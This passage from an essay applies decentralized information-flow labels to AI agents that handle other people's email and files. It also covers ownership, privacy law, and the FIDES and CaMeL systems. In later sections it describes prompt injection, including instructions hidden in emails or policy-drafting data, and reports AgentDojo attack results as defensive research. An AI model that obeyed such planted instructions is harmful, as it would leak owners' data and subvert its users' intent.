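
Bob's policy covers itself, and the empty-reader policy covers Preparer's policy. If WebTax tried to send the form over an open network channel, which has the label {}, the right-hand side of the check would contain only {Preparer: }. Preparer does not act for Bob, so this policy would not cover Bob's and the check would fail. Bob can therefore use WebTax without inspecting its code, as long as something he trusts enforces the rules.

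Preparer has to judge whether the finished form reveals too much of its database. Bob could learn something about the firm's methods by requesting enough forms and analyzing them carefully. Myers and Liskov suggest charging more for each form than the information it reveals is worth. They also advise giving Preparer's authority only to the small routine that releases the form, so that a mistake elsewhere in WebTax cannot expose the database.

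A release can also hand over control of the data. In the medical study from the 1997 paper, a trusted program holds the patients' authority and prepares abridged records for the researchers. It replaces each patient's policy with one that the researchers own. The researchers later publish their results by removing that policy, and the patients have no further say. Similarly, Ben would still control his policy on the brief if the agent only added Eli as a reader, but he would lose all control of the brief if the agent replaced that policy with one that Ana owned.

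### Can Ana send the brief to Eli?

Suppose Ana's agent wants a copy of the brief with Eli on every list:

L₂ = {Ana: Ana, Dita, Eli; Ben: Ben, Ana, Dita, Eli; Chen: Chen, Ana, Dita, Eli}

The agent runs with Ana's authority, so L_A = {Ana: }. The check takes the brief's existing policies one at a time:

1. Ana's policy passes, because {Ana: } covers it.
2. Ben's policy fails. Only a policy whose owner acts for Ben could cover it, and the only candidate is Ben's policy in L₂. That policy admits Eli, whom the original keeps out.
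3. Chen's policy fails for the same reason.

The agent cannot get around this by leaving Ben's policy out of L₂, because no policy in L₂ would then cover the original. It also cannot rewrite the policy with Ana as owner, because Ana does not act for Ben.

If Ben also grants his authority, L_A becomes {Ana: ; Ben: } and his policy passes. Chen's still fails, so the agent cannot produce L₂, but it can produce

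{Ana: Ana, Dita, Eli; Ben: Ben, Ana, Dita, Eli; Chen: Chen, Ana, Dita}.

The effective readers are still Ana and Dita. But the label now includes Ben's approval, so nobody will have to ask him again if Chen agrees next week. Once the program has Chen's authority as well, all three policies allow Eli as a reader, and the effective readers become Ana, Dita and Eli.

| Program's authority | Ana's policy | Ben's policy | Chen's policy | May Eli read the brief? |
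|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | passes | fails | fails | No |
| Ana and Ben | passes | passes | fails | No |
| Ben and Chen | passes | passes | passes | Yes |
| Ana, Ben and Chen | passes | passes | passes | Yes |

Ana's authority doesn't change the result. Her policy already permits Eli, and her authority has no effect on the other two policies. She is the agent's user and the brief goes out under her name, but neither fact affects the label check.

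Bhardwaj and Prasad write Ben ∧ Chen for a joint principal that acts for both Ben and Chen. A program with that principal's authority could release the brief. The bank example from 1997 shows one way to choose that program. Customers own their account data, and the bank owns its record of total assets. A program that updates the total after a withdrawal must use both. Myers and Liskov give both parties' authority to a small "totaller", which might be a certified standard component that customers trust more than the rest of the bank's software. For Ana's brief, the equivalent would be a short release program outside the language model, because giving Ben's and Chen's authority to the model would let it release anything they own.

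### Checking a program before it runs

Myers and Liskov built the model into Jif (Java Information Flow), an extension of the Java programming language. A programmer attaches labels to the types of variables, so int{p: p} is a whole number that p owns and only p may read. The compiler infers many of the other labels and rejects any program whose flows break the rules.

Jif also catches the implicit flows that Denning described, in which a program reveals a value by what it does next. It uses a *program-counter label*, which records what someone could learn from knowing that the program has reached a certain line. Suppose a program sets x to 1 only if a secret b is true. Inside that branch, the program-counter label includes the label of b, so the compiler permits the assignment only if x is at least as restricted as b.

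A run-time check can leak information by failing. If a monitor stopped this program only when b was true, anyone who could see whether it stopped would learn b. A compile-time error reveals something about the program but nothing about the data it will later handle.

The 2000 article illustrates Jif with a password checker. The password file belongs to the system administrator, root, and the program must tell a user whether a guess was right. The answer depends on the secret file, so it initially carries root's policy. The program has root's authority, so it can remove that policy, and it does so only from the yes-or-no answer. Each guess still reveals a little about the file, though much less than one bit if passwords are hard to guess. The model leaves people to judge whether such a leak is acceptable.

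The sentence about Ben's offer fitting Chen's budget similarly discloses the result of one comparison but neither figure. The password checker's author could estimate how much each answer gives away, but Chen would find this harder because what Eli can learn from the comparison depends on what Eli already knows about Ben's prices.

Jif aims for a property called *noninterference*, which means that what a person can observe does not depend on data that person may not read. Deliberate release is the only exception. If Ben never gives his authority to any running program, the property should hold for all his restrictions. As of 2000, Myers and Liskov had not proved this for the whole language, whose more complex features were hard to handle with the usual methods of proof. Jif also did not support programs with several threads or prevent someone from inferring secrets from how long a program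 takes.

### What a language model breaks

These guarantees depend on a trusted platform, correct labels, and a program whose internal flows someone can check.

The trusted platform includes the hardware, the operating system, the means of confirming who people are, and whatever checks the labels. An agent can have such a platform if the model is not part of it. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling information flow in agents, places its reference monitor, descriptions of what each tool does, and sources of authority inside the trusted part and leaves the model outside. The model can propose any tool call, but it cannot create an authorization. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) is less cautious and assumes that the model that plans the agent's actions is trustworthy.

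Owners must also trust the platform. Myers and Liskov point out that if WebTax ran on a computer Bob fully controlled, he could steal Preparer's database. Ben is in Preparer's position because Ana's company chose the platform that handles his email. If the model runs on another firm's servers, his email goes there as well. A label on the brief cannot protect him from either company.

Data handled by a language model can still be labeled correctly, but a person or a program has to assign the labels. Ben's email, for example, arrives without a policy attached. When a component assigns labels automatically, APPA assumes that they are at least as restrictive as a complete manual labeling would have been. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which a labeler would violate by marking Ben's price as public.

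Only the assumption about internal flows fails outright. A language model has no assignments and branches for a compiler like Jif's to follow, and no known analysis can prove that Chen's file had no effect on a particular sentence in the model's output.

One alternative is to estimate the influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tracks how untrusted content affects agents, through both copied text and implicit flows, and its labels include a confidence score between 0 and 1. Such scores may be good enough for spotting suspicious behavior, but Chen's policy has no rule for text that has a 20% chance of depending on his budget.

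The relabeling rule shows why the conservative assumption, that every item in the context influenced the output, is a safe substitute. Let C be the set of items the model was given and D the unknown subset that actually affected the text. Every item in D is also in C, so the join of the labels in C contains every policy in the join of the labels in D. Therefore

⊔D ⊑ ⊔C,

and giving the text the label ⊔C is a safe relabeling, whatever D turns out to be. The argument works only if C is complete. It has to include earlier messages, stored memories and tool results, as well as any restricted information that determined whether the agent called the model at all.

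Myers and Liskov considered much the same approach for ordinary programs, in which a monitor could restrict everything a program wrote after it had read a secret. They thought this too restrictive to be practical and built Jif to avoid it. Agent designers have returned to the idea because they cannot inspect how information flows inside a model the way a compiler inspects code.

They can still check the program around the model. *SPA* (2026), another system for securing agents, goes through an agent's plan step by step, keeping a label for each variable and a program-counter label much like Jif's. The plan may call a separate model, with no access to tools, to process data. The checker can't trace how that model uses its inputs, so it gives the output the combined labels of all the inputs and of the circumstances in which the plan called the model.

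This method would help Ana if it used decentralized labels. A plan that gives all three items to one model call and sends the result to Dita and Eli would fail the check. If the plan used two calls and gave one of them only Ana's notes, that call's output would be labeled {Ana: Ana, Dita, Eli}, and the agent could send it to Eli. A plan might also send Eli a fixed message, "let's go ahead", only if the offer fits the budget. The message contains nothing from Ben or Chen, but the decision to send it depends on data from both, so the program-counter label would include their policies and the check would fail.

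Checking the program around an agent does not give the agent all the protection Jif is meant to provide. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents that also uses conservative joins, explicitly does not establish noninterference. It also does not try to detect automatically when a text is independent of one of its sources, or to control what recipients do after delivery.

The conservative rule also leaves Chen's policy on messages that don't depend on his file. Ana must then ask Chen to release a message that has nothing to do with him, or have the agent start again without his file. To avoid this, some researchers try to identify which inputs influenced a message and drop the policies of the rest, but they may miss an input that mattered.

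## Who counts as the owner of an email, a shared document or a colleague's file?

In every check so far, the labels named Ben as the owner of his email and Chen as the owner of his budget. Myers and Liskov's rules would also work if Ana owned all three items, and her agent could then send Eli the brief without asking anyone else. The model doesn't determine who owns an item, so someone has to name the owners before the first check, and each item has several plausible candidates.

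### Six claims on three items

A person or organization might claim a say over data because they wrote it, received it, hold the account that contains it, employ someone involved, run the service that stores it, or appear in it. The table shows the label that results from accepting each claim alone. N, E and B are the original reader lists of the notes, the email and the budget. Company is Ana and Chen's employer, and Supplier is Ben's.

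| Claim | Ana's notes | Ben's email | Chen's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | {Ana: N} | {Ben: E} | {Chen: B} |
| Recipient | none | {Ana: E} | {Ana: B; Dita: B} |
| Account holder | {Ana: N} | {Ana: E} | {Chen: B} |
| Employer | {Company: N} | {Company: E} or {Supplier: E} | {Company: B} |
| Platform | {NotesHost: N} | {MailHost: E} | {DriveHost: B} |
| Data subject | a policy for each person mentioned | a policy for each person mentioned | a policy for each person whose pay it shows |

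In the first five rows, the reader lists stay the same and only who can add Eli changes. A system could therefore record the wrong owner for months, and nobody would notice until someone asked for a release.

Ownership of Ana's notes can be unclear even though she is both author and account holder. If she typed up a phone call in which Ben mentioned a price, treating the author as the owner would give her sole control of a figure that Ben would have owned had he emailed it. Her employer also has a claim to notes she wrote for work.

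People who receive an email often assume they may forward it, and most senders know this, which favors Ana's claim to Ben's message. But Ben chose whom to write to, and his price could hurt him if it reached a competitor through a consultant. A label can give both of them a say. The label {Ben: E; Ana: E} requires both to agree before Eli can read the email. To let either decide alone, the system could create a principal called Thread, declare that Ben and Ana each act for it, and label the email {Thread: E}. Ben then couldn't stop Ana from sharing the email with Eli.

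Chen may control his budget file day to day without having final authority over it. Vaidyanathan, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025) address this in *Ownership and Flow Primitives for Scalable Consent Management in Digital Public Infrastructures* by dividing ownership into kinds. In their example, a university remains the "primary owner" of a student's transcript, and the student becomes its "conferred owner". She can share it with an employer but can't alter it, and the university can confirm it to that employer without her consent unless regulations prevent this.

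The label model has only one kind of owner, but two policies can produce a similar division of power. Suppose every employee acts for a group called Staff, and the budget carries

{Company: Staff; Chen: Chen, Ana, Dita}.

Chen can open the file to any colleague by changing his own policy. Eli is an outsider, so adding him also requires the company's authority. A label owned by both Chen and the company probably fits most office files better than one owned by either alone.

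The platform has the weakest claim to ownership. MailHost has to handle Ben's email to deliver it, so Ben must trust it, but making it an owner would also let it choose new readers for the email.

### An employer who can overrule Chen but not Ben

Suppose Company acts for Ana and Chen, and so has all their powers, but doesn't act for Ben. If a release program runs with Company's authority, the brief's original label passes the check for Ana's and Chen's policies but fails it for Ben's, so Eli still can't read the brief. If Supplier, Ben's employer, acts for Ben, it could release the brief even if Ben refused.

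The choice of owner for the email now matters more. If its label is {Thread: E}, Company could release Ben's email without asking Ana or Ben, because Company acts for Ana and Ana acts for Thread.

When Ben lists Ana as a reader, her employer also gains the right to read his email, because a principal who acts for a reader may read too. So does any lawyer, auditor or administrator who acts for the company. Few people who send email to a business address would be surprised by that. Less obviously, the company could declare that Eli acts for Ana, which would make him a reader of Ben's email with no release and no change to its label. Ana could make the same declaration herself.

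Sharing one email this way would be reckless, because Eli would also gain Ana's other powers unless the system separated reading from declassifying, as Myers and Liskov suggested. How well Ben's policy protects him therefore depends on how well Ana's side controls its delegations. An agent system for several firms should probably not let such a declaration make an outsider a reader, even though the original model would allow it.

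A blanket acts-for relation also gives Company power over Ana's private messages. Roles can limit this. Ana and Company could both act for a role called AnaWork, which would own her work notes, while Ana alone would own her private ones. Somebody would still have to separate the two in a mailbox that contains both.

### When Ben writes about somebody else

Suppose Ben sends a second email saying that delivery will be two weeks late because Farah, who runs his warehouse, is in hospital. Ana asks her agent to update Eli. Farah neither wrote nor received Ben's email, but it discloses information about her health.

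*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) describes the general problem of *interdependent privacy*, in which one person's decisions about data affect the privacy of others, who may not use the service or know about it. A label could treat Farah in at least three ways.

| Label of the second email | Effective readers | Who must agree before Eli reads it |
|---|---|---|
| {Ben: Ben, Ana, Dita} | Ben, Ana, Dita | Ben |
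| {Ben: Ben, Ana, Dita; Farah: Farah, Ben} | Ben | Ben and Farah |
| {Ben: Ben, Ana, Dita; Farah: Farah, Ben, Ana, Dita} | Ben, Ana, Dita | Ben and Farah |

The first label gives Farah no say. The second matches what she might have wanted but would stop the agent from showing Ana a message in her own inbox. The third, which seems the fairest, allows the disclosure Ben has already made and gives Farah control over any further one. Under all three, Farah can't read the email about herself, because Ben's list leaves her out.

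The third label is difficult because somebody else has to write Farah's policy. She doesn't know the email exists and has no account with Ana's company. If nobody can reach her, her policy amounts to a permanent refusal. The supplier could act for her, but its interest in explaining a late delivery differs from her interest in keeping her illness private.

Myers and Liskov made patients the owners of their records in the medical study, so the model allows a data subject to be an owner. In that study, however, a trusted program already held the patients' authority. Some writing on assistants defines "principal" in a way that excludes people like Farah. Chen and colleagues, for example, reserve the word for users whose instructions, goals or resources an assistant should represent.

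Splitting the email would make Farah's position easier to handle. The new delivery date could have only Ben's policy, and the reason for the delay could have both Ben's and Farah's. With Ben's consent, the agent could then write to Eli using only the delivery date.

The labeling software would first have to detect that Farah appears in the data. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 short scenarios involving items such as group photos, contact lists and shared calendars. Each scenario had a primary subject and at least one secondary subject, another person exposed by the same data. Six models scored above 90% when asked whether the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% when asked to identify the secondary subjects.

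The high scores mean little, because the correct answer to the ownership question was always yes. The low scores are more relevant to Farah, although the models tested are from the 2024 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and newer ones may well do better. Even a model that identified every person named in a file would miss some people whose information it contains. If Chen's department employs one engineer, the budget line for engineering salaries reveals that engineer's pay without naming anyone.

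### Opening a file and passing it on

Copying permissions from the service that stores a file does not settle these questions. In Google Drive, for example, anyone who can edit a file can also share it with new people unless the owner switches that off, according to Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing*. A separate setting controls who may download, print or copy the file. Stony Brook University's guide *Controlling Google Docs Sharing Permissions* explains that people who can only view a file or comment on it may do all three by default.

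The owner's control over a file is limited. Someone with editing rights to a folder can share the whole folder, including a file whose owner has barred editors from sharing it directly. An administrator can stop even a file's owner from downloading, copying or printing it. Google also warns that none of its controls can stop people from sharing a file's contents in other ways, and an agent's summary is one of those ways.

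Software that turns Drive permissions into labels therefore has to interpret them. If Chen only let Ana view the budget, she belongs on his list of readers. If he made her an editor and left the default sharing setting in place, Drive would let her add Eli, and in the label model adding readers is a power of the owner. But Chen may never have looked at the setting, so it is weak evidence that he meant to give her that power. The power also covers only one file, so an acts-for declaration would be too broad.

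*Contextual integrity*, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, explains why access and onward sharing need separate answers. It holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that have to fit: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

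When Ben emails his price to Ana, he is a supplier making an offer to a possible customer. When her agent reports on that price to Eli, the sender and the recipient are different, and Ben never stated any terms for the new flow. His permission for the first flow doesn't determine whether the second is allowed. Custom might still allow it, for example if buyers in Ben's trade routinely show quotes to consultants who have promised to keep them confidential.

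Ben may nevertheless want stricter limits on disclosure than the norm in his trade. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) argues that agents should consider each person's own privacy boundaries, because a disclosure that general norms permit may still exceed what the people involved would accept. Ben can record such a boundary in an owner policy. The norm is more useful as a default for the many senders who never write a policy.

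### What the law settles

American law comes close to the arrangement in which either party to an email can release it. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, or the Stored Communications Act, forbids companies that offer email or storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of messages. One exception, section 2702(b)(3), lets a provider disclose a message with the lawful consent of its originator or an addressee. For remote storage and processing services, the subscriber's consent is also enough, and the subscriber could be Ana's employer.

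If that section covers Ana's mail provider, her consent permits the provider to give Ben's email to the company that runs her agent, even if Ben objects. The section doesn't require the provider to do so, because it lists only what a provider "may" disclose. It doesn't cover whether Ana may pass the price to Eli, because it restricts service providers. It also doesn't release her from any confidentiality agreement with Ben. A mail server that her company ran only for its staff might fall outside the section, since it would not serve the public.

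Another exception allows disclosure to an addressee's "agent". Section 2702 doesn't specify whether a program can be one, and software companies' use of the same word is not a good reason to assume that it can. Farah has no role in these exceptions because she is neither originator nor addressee.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), starts from the data subject instead. It protects natural persons, so it covers Farah's illness but generally not a firm's price. The original label on Ben's email protects the price but does not include Farah.

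Three of the GDPR's provisions bear on Ana's agent:

- **Joint controllers.** A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 26, parties who decide this together must agree openly on who carries out which duties, and the data subject can exercise her rights against each of them. If Ana's company and the agent's supplier made those decisions jointly, Farah could turn to either. The article doesn't make them owners of her data, and it doesn't require every controller to approve each email.
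- **Copies and other people's rights.** Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, and Article 15(4) says that the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. If Farah asked Ana's company for her data, it might have to give her the sentence about the hospital while removing confidential details about others. Ben would have no automatic veto. The article also gives Ana no permission to write to Eli.
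- **The household exemption.** Under Article 2(2)(c), the regulation doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activity. Recital 18 explains that such activity has no connection to professional or commercial work, so Ana can't rely on the exemption for a purchasing brief. She might if her agent were sorting family letters, but the recital says that the regulation still applies to companies that supply the means of processing.

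Article 15 could require a disclosure that every label in Farah's table forbids. An agent system therefore needs a way to make legally required disclosures without the owner's authority. The design by Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly lets public health or national security rules override an owner's policy.

Responsibility can also fall on the person who installs a device. Liu and colleagues examined the privacy policies of 20 makers of video doorbells and smart cameras. Some makers acknowledged bystanders, but mainly in disclaimers that left the device's owner responsible for them. Some also described the owner as the controller and themselves as processors, who handle data on the controller's behalf. In *Fairhurst v. Woodard*, a 2021 British case, the court sided with a woman against a neighbor whose cameras had recorded her property. Agent suppliers could write similar disclaimers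 that leave Ana's company responsible for its use of Ben's and Farah's data.

Both laws give particular powers and duties to people in particular roles, but neither names an owner in the label model's sense. A system could use those roles to choose its default labels, although it would need different defaults for Ben's price and Farah's illness.

### Who may write the policy

Someone still has to turn these claims into labels. Ana's agent is the obvious candidate because it already reads every message, but Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Subjects, Not Authors* that an agent should never have the final say over the rules that bind it. They study dataspaces, where organizations exchange data under machine-readable agreements, and use trade paperwork such as certificates of origin as their example.

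Here, the "author" of a policy means the party whose act makes it binding, whoever wrote the words. An agent may draft a policy, but a person must approve it. The approval applies to that exact draft, works only once and soon expires. These precautions matter because an attacker could hide instructions in data the agent reads while drafting, for example in a column name, and so influence the rules that will govern the attacker's own agents.

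Lee and Lee tested 90 single edits to a sample agreement, comparing the decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after each one. Seventy-five edits changed what someone could obtain or weakened a duty, such as the duty to anonymize a field. Six left the policy's text unchanged and only moved a field, such as the one naming the consignee (the party due to receive a shipment), into a less sensitive class. All six allowed requests that the agreement had previously refused, and a checker that compared only the policy text passed them all.

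Naming an owner has the same kind of effect. If Ana's agent recorded Ana as the owner of Ben's email, Ben would lose his veto even though no rule in the label model had changed. Lee and Lee treat reclassification as a policy change and send it to a person for review, which caught all six edits in their test. A system for Ana should do the same when anyone proposes a new owner.

Review takes time, and in the simulations a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organizations, depending on how often the organizations submitted drafts. The 90 edits were deliberately constructed, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. The test counted an edit as caught once it went to review, whether or not a busy reviewer would have spotted the danger.

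Even a well-written policy protects data only if the system can find it. In a separate test, code that removed protected fields before the model received them succeeded in all 105 cases with clearly named fields. It failed in all seven measurable cases from a harder set, in which the protected value appeared in places such as free text or a scanned attachment. Ben's remark about Farah is also free text, so this kind of code might miss it.

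Lee and Lee also propose that owners limit delegation. Ben, for example, could let Ana's agent read his email but restrict what it could authorize other agents to obtain. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that Ana's agent could still paste information it has into another agent's prompt.

Thornton and colleagues tested whether a model can safely label documents if it works in advance and never sees an attacker's request. They used 105 invented documents, mostly clinical and office records. An annotator gave each document a sensitivity level and a list of the job roles that could read it. Ordinary code then used those labels, and records of which staff were responsible for which patients, to decide access for 2,520 combinations of requester and document. Next, the researchers had six models, in seven configurations, write the labels instead.

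The models chose the same sensitivity level as the annotator for 78% to 86% of the documents, but they reproduced the annotator's exact list of readers for 23% to 80%. GPT-5.4 had the best score on sensitivity and the worst on readers. When the researchers repeated the same labeling request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that a document's contents can't determine who should receive it. A model can recognize a medical record from its text, but it can't tell from the text which staff a particular clinic has decided to trust. The exact-match scores probably overstate the practical harm, since the models' labels wrongly released between 9 and 64 of the 2,520 combinations. Some of the errors may also be reasonable disagreements, because there was only one annotator. But the changes between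 identical runs don't depend on the annotator's judgment, and they are hard to accept in a policy.

They recommend that a model draft the description of each document and an accountable "Policy Authority" decide who may read it, but they haven't yet evaluated that arrangement. It would suit Chen's budget, because his company can appoint someone to decide. Ben's email involves two firms, so an approver from Ana's firm would be deciding for Ben and Farah, who had no part in the appointment. A cautious default would be to record the sender as the owner of incoming mail and add a policy for anyone whose health or other sensitive details the mail discloses. If that default is too strict, Ana has to ask Ben an unnecessary question, whereas wrongly recording Ana as the owner could let Eli see the price before Ben hears that it was shared.

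## Is a list of permitted readers enough?

An owner policy has to name an owner, and several people could claim to own Ben's email or Chen's budget. FIDES, CaMeL and APPA, three recent security systems for agents, avoid that question because their labels list who may read a piece of data but not who set the restriction. Their main purpose is to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

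### Reader lists in FIDES

FIDES is a Microsoft system that tracks labels while an agent works and checks them before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of confidentiality label for it. The simpler kind marks data as public or secret. The richer kind is the set of users who may read the data. If the agent derives something from two items with reader sets S₁ and S₂, the result gets the intersection:

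S₁ ⊔ S₂ = S₁ ∩ S₂

Before the agent sends data labeled S to a set of recipients R, FIDES can check that

R ⊆ S,

which means that every recipient must be a permitted reader. A follow-up paper by several of the same researchers, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, calls this the *permitted flow* policy.

For Ana's brief, the intersection is {Ana, Dita}, the same effective readers that the decentralized label gives, so Dita passes the check and Eli fails it.

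FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. Ben's email would normally be untrusted because an outsider wrote it. If the model that plans the agent's actions read the email directly, every later action would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variable and write a summary. FIDES stores the summary in another variable with the combined labels of its inputs, and the planning model can email the summary without reading it.

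Some policies allow a message even if it fails the permitted-flow check. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the email tool send a message if every recipient was a permitted reader or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. They describe this as a form of *robust declassification*. An attacker can't have caused a decision made in a trusted context, so the system treats the release as intentional.

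Ana's request would qualify because she named Eli herself and the agent can produce the brief without showing Ben's email to the planning model. Under the permissive policy, FIDES would send Eli the brief even though he isn't on the brief's list of readers. Ben's restriction would stop an attacker, but not Ana, from sending his price to Eli.

FIDES can also make exceptions based on how much information an answer can carry. It can force the second model to answer only yes or no, record that restriction in the label, and let a policy treat the answer more leniently than free text. This is a sensible defence against hidden instructions, because a yes-or-no answer is too short to contain them. It would protect Chen poorly, because a yes or no is enough to reveal whether Ben's offer fits the budget. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed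 it.

The formal guarantee from Costa and colleagues, called *explicit secrecy*, covers data that the agent passes along but not implicit flows, such as what an observer could infer from the order of its tool calls. They judged full noninterference, which would also rule out implicit flows, too restrictive for agents.

### Readers and sources in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also separates planning from reading. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any emails or files. To extract something from an email, the program calls a second model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others.

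Each value carries a label with two parts. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, one part records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which gives CaMeL's labels a formal definition, allows the readers to be either unrestricted or a finite set. It joins the two parts separately, so combining values adds sources and narrows the readers. If the system started with the reader lists in Ana's example, her brief would have

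Sources = {Ana's notes, Ben's email, Chen's budget}
Readers = {Ana, Dita}

Before running a tool, the interpreter passes the proposed call and its labels to a policy, an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy that required every recipient to be a permitted reader would deny the email to Eli.

When a check fails, the system can ask the user to approve the call instead of ending the task. In Willison's example, the agent emails a known, trusted address without asking but checks with the user before emailing an unknown one. For the brief, the system would ask Ana, although the restrictions that exclude Eli belong to Ben and Chen.

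The failure would also come late, because CaMeL checks each call as the program reaches it. By then the agent would already have found the files and written the brief. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that examines the whole program before it runs and can send it back to the planning model for repair. But any requirement that depends on reader sets is still checked by CaMeL while the program runs.

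### What the AgentDojo results measure

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. It also has 36 attack tasks, in which instructions planted in the data direct the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had wrongly scored as successful attacks.

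The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's o1.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the loss, and FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with the same checks. Some of the remaining failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may complete more tasks. Protection against attacks should depend less on the model, because ordinary code makes the final decision.

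None of this tests ownership. AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers had to supply them. They suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although they acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. In the travel setting, no task broke a confidentiality restriction.

AgentDojo's scoring doesn't account for Ben or Chen either. It records only whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's. An agent that sent Ana's brief to Eli would get full marks, because it would have done what its user wanted without helping any attacker.

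*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* adds a count of how often an agent needs human approval. Its agent, Prudentia, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo. The count includes only tasks the agent completed and assumes the human would approve every call that broke a policy. Ana's approval of the email to Eli would add one to the count whether or not she had the right to give it.

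### Two outputs with the same readers

Suppose Ana also has a private note about how she plans to negotiate, which only she and Dita may read. Her agent turns it into a short memo, using nothing else. Ana then decides that Eli should see both the memo and the brief. Their decentralized labels are very different:

- **Memo:** {Ana: Ana, Dita}
- **Brief:** {Ana: Ana, Dita, Eli; Ben: Ben, Ana, Dita; Chen: Chen, Ana, Dita}

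Reduced to a list of readers, both become {Ana, Dita}.

Ana set the only restriction on the memo, so a program with her authority may add Eli as a reader. The same program can't release the brief to him, because Ben's and Chen's policies exclude him. A rule based only on the reader list, the user and the recipient has the same inputs in both cases ({Ana, Dita}, Ana and Eli), so it gives the same answer for both documents and is wrong about one of them.

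Two of the policies that Costa and colleagues tested make opposite mistakes here. Their permissive policy for email would send both documents because Ana asked for it in a trusted context. Their restrictive policy for adding people to calendar events requires both a trusted context and permitted recipients. It would block both documents if the email tool used it.

| Rule | May Eli get the memo? | May Eli get the brief? |
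|---|---|---|
| FIDES, permissive policy | Yes | Yes |
| FIDES, restrictive policy | No | No |
| Decentralized label, with Ana's authority | Yes | No |

Asking Ana for approval doesn't solve the problem. She is the right person to ask about the memo but not about the brief, and the system can't distinguish the two cases from the list. She might remember that the brief draws on Ben's email, but then the protection depends on her memory.

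Myers and Liskov warned of this loss in 1997 when they wrote that merging the owners' reader lists would "reduce the power of declassification". A plain reader list loses even more because it doesn't record the owners.

CaMeL's record of sources does distinguish the two documents, because the memo has one source and the brief has three. A policy could look up each source's owner and current readers to rebuild the owner policies and work out who excludes Eli. This works only if the original items still exist with their sharing lists intact, and if each source name identifies a particular email or file. A source called "mailbox" could mean anyone who has ever written to Ana.

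FIDES could instead take a clue from its integrity label, which can be the set of everyone who might have written the data. A join takes the union of those sets, so the memo's set would contain Ana, and the brief's would contain Ana, Ben and Chen. But if Dita can edit Chen's budget, she would be in the set too, even if Chen never gave her the power to release it. The set also wouldn't show that Ana already permits Eli to read her notes, so the system might ask her unnecessarily.

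A system can instead record ownership outside the label, as in the register of protected records that Shim and colleagues built for FlowSeal. It can also use another kind of label, such as disjunction category labels, which use logical formulas about principals. Either way, the system has to keep information that the merged list discards.

### When the simpler label is enough

A reader list loses nothing until someone makes an exception. To see why, write E(L) for the effective readers of a decentralized label L, and assume for now that each principal acts only for itself. Joining two labels takes the union of their policies, and a reader must satisfy every policy, so

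E(L₁ ⊔ L₂) = E(L₁) ∩ E(L₂).

The right-hand side is FIDES's join. If each item starts with the correct list of readers, intersecting the lists gives the correct effective readers however many times items are combined. The permitted-flow check then allows the same recipients as Myers and Liskov's 1997 test for output channels. The two approaches differ only after someone uses an owner's authority to relax a policy.

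Groups complicate this slightly. If Chen shares his budget with the purchasing group, a system can replace the group's name with its current members before taking the intersection. But someone who leaves the group next week would still be on the list for anything the agent derived from the budget before then. A label that names the group would reflect the change if the system rechecked membership before sending data.

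The simpler label also suits an agent whose user can authorize every exception. If the agent only handled Ana's own notes, she would always be the right person to ask. The same is true of a company's internal files if everyone accepts that one office can release them. Much everyday work is like this, and owner policies would add little to it.

The strongest practical argument for reader lists is that they often already exist. An email has a sender and recipients, and a shared file has a list of people who can open it. Software can copy these lists without deciding who owns each item, so it can't record the wrong owner.

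Copied lists can still be wrong. If Ben emailed only Ana and told her by phone that Dita could see his price, a rule based on the sender and recipients would leave Dita out and wrongly withhold the brief from her. A copied list could also include too many people, for example if Chen had shared his budget with the whole company for convenience and never meant anyone to circulate it.

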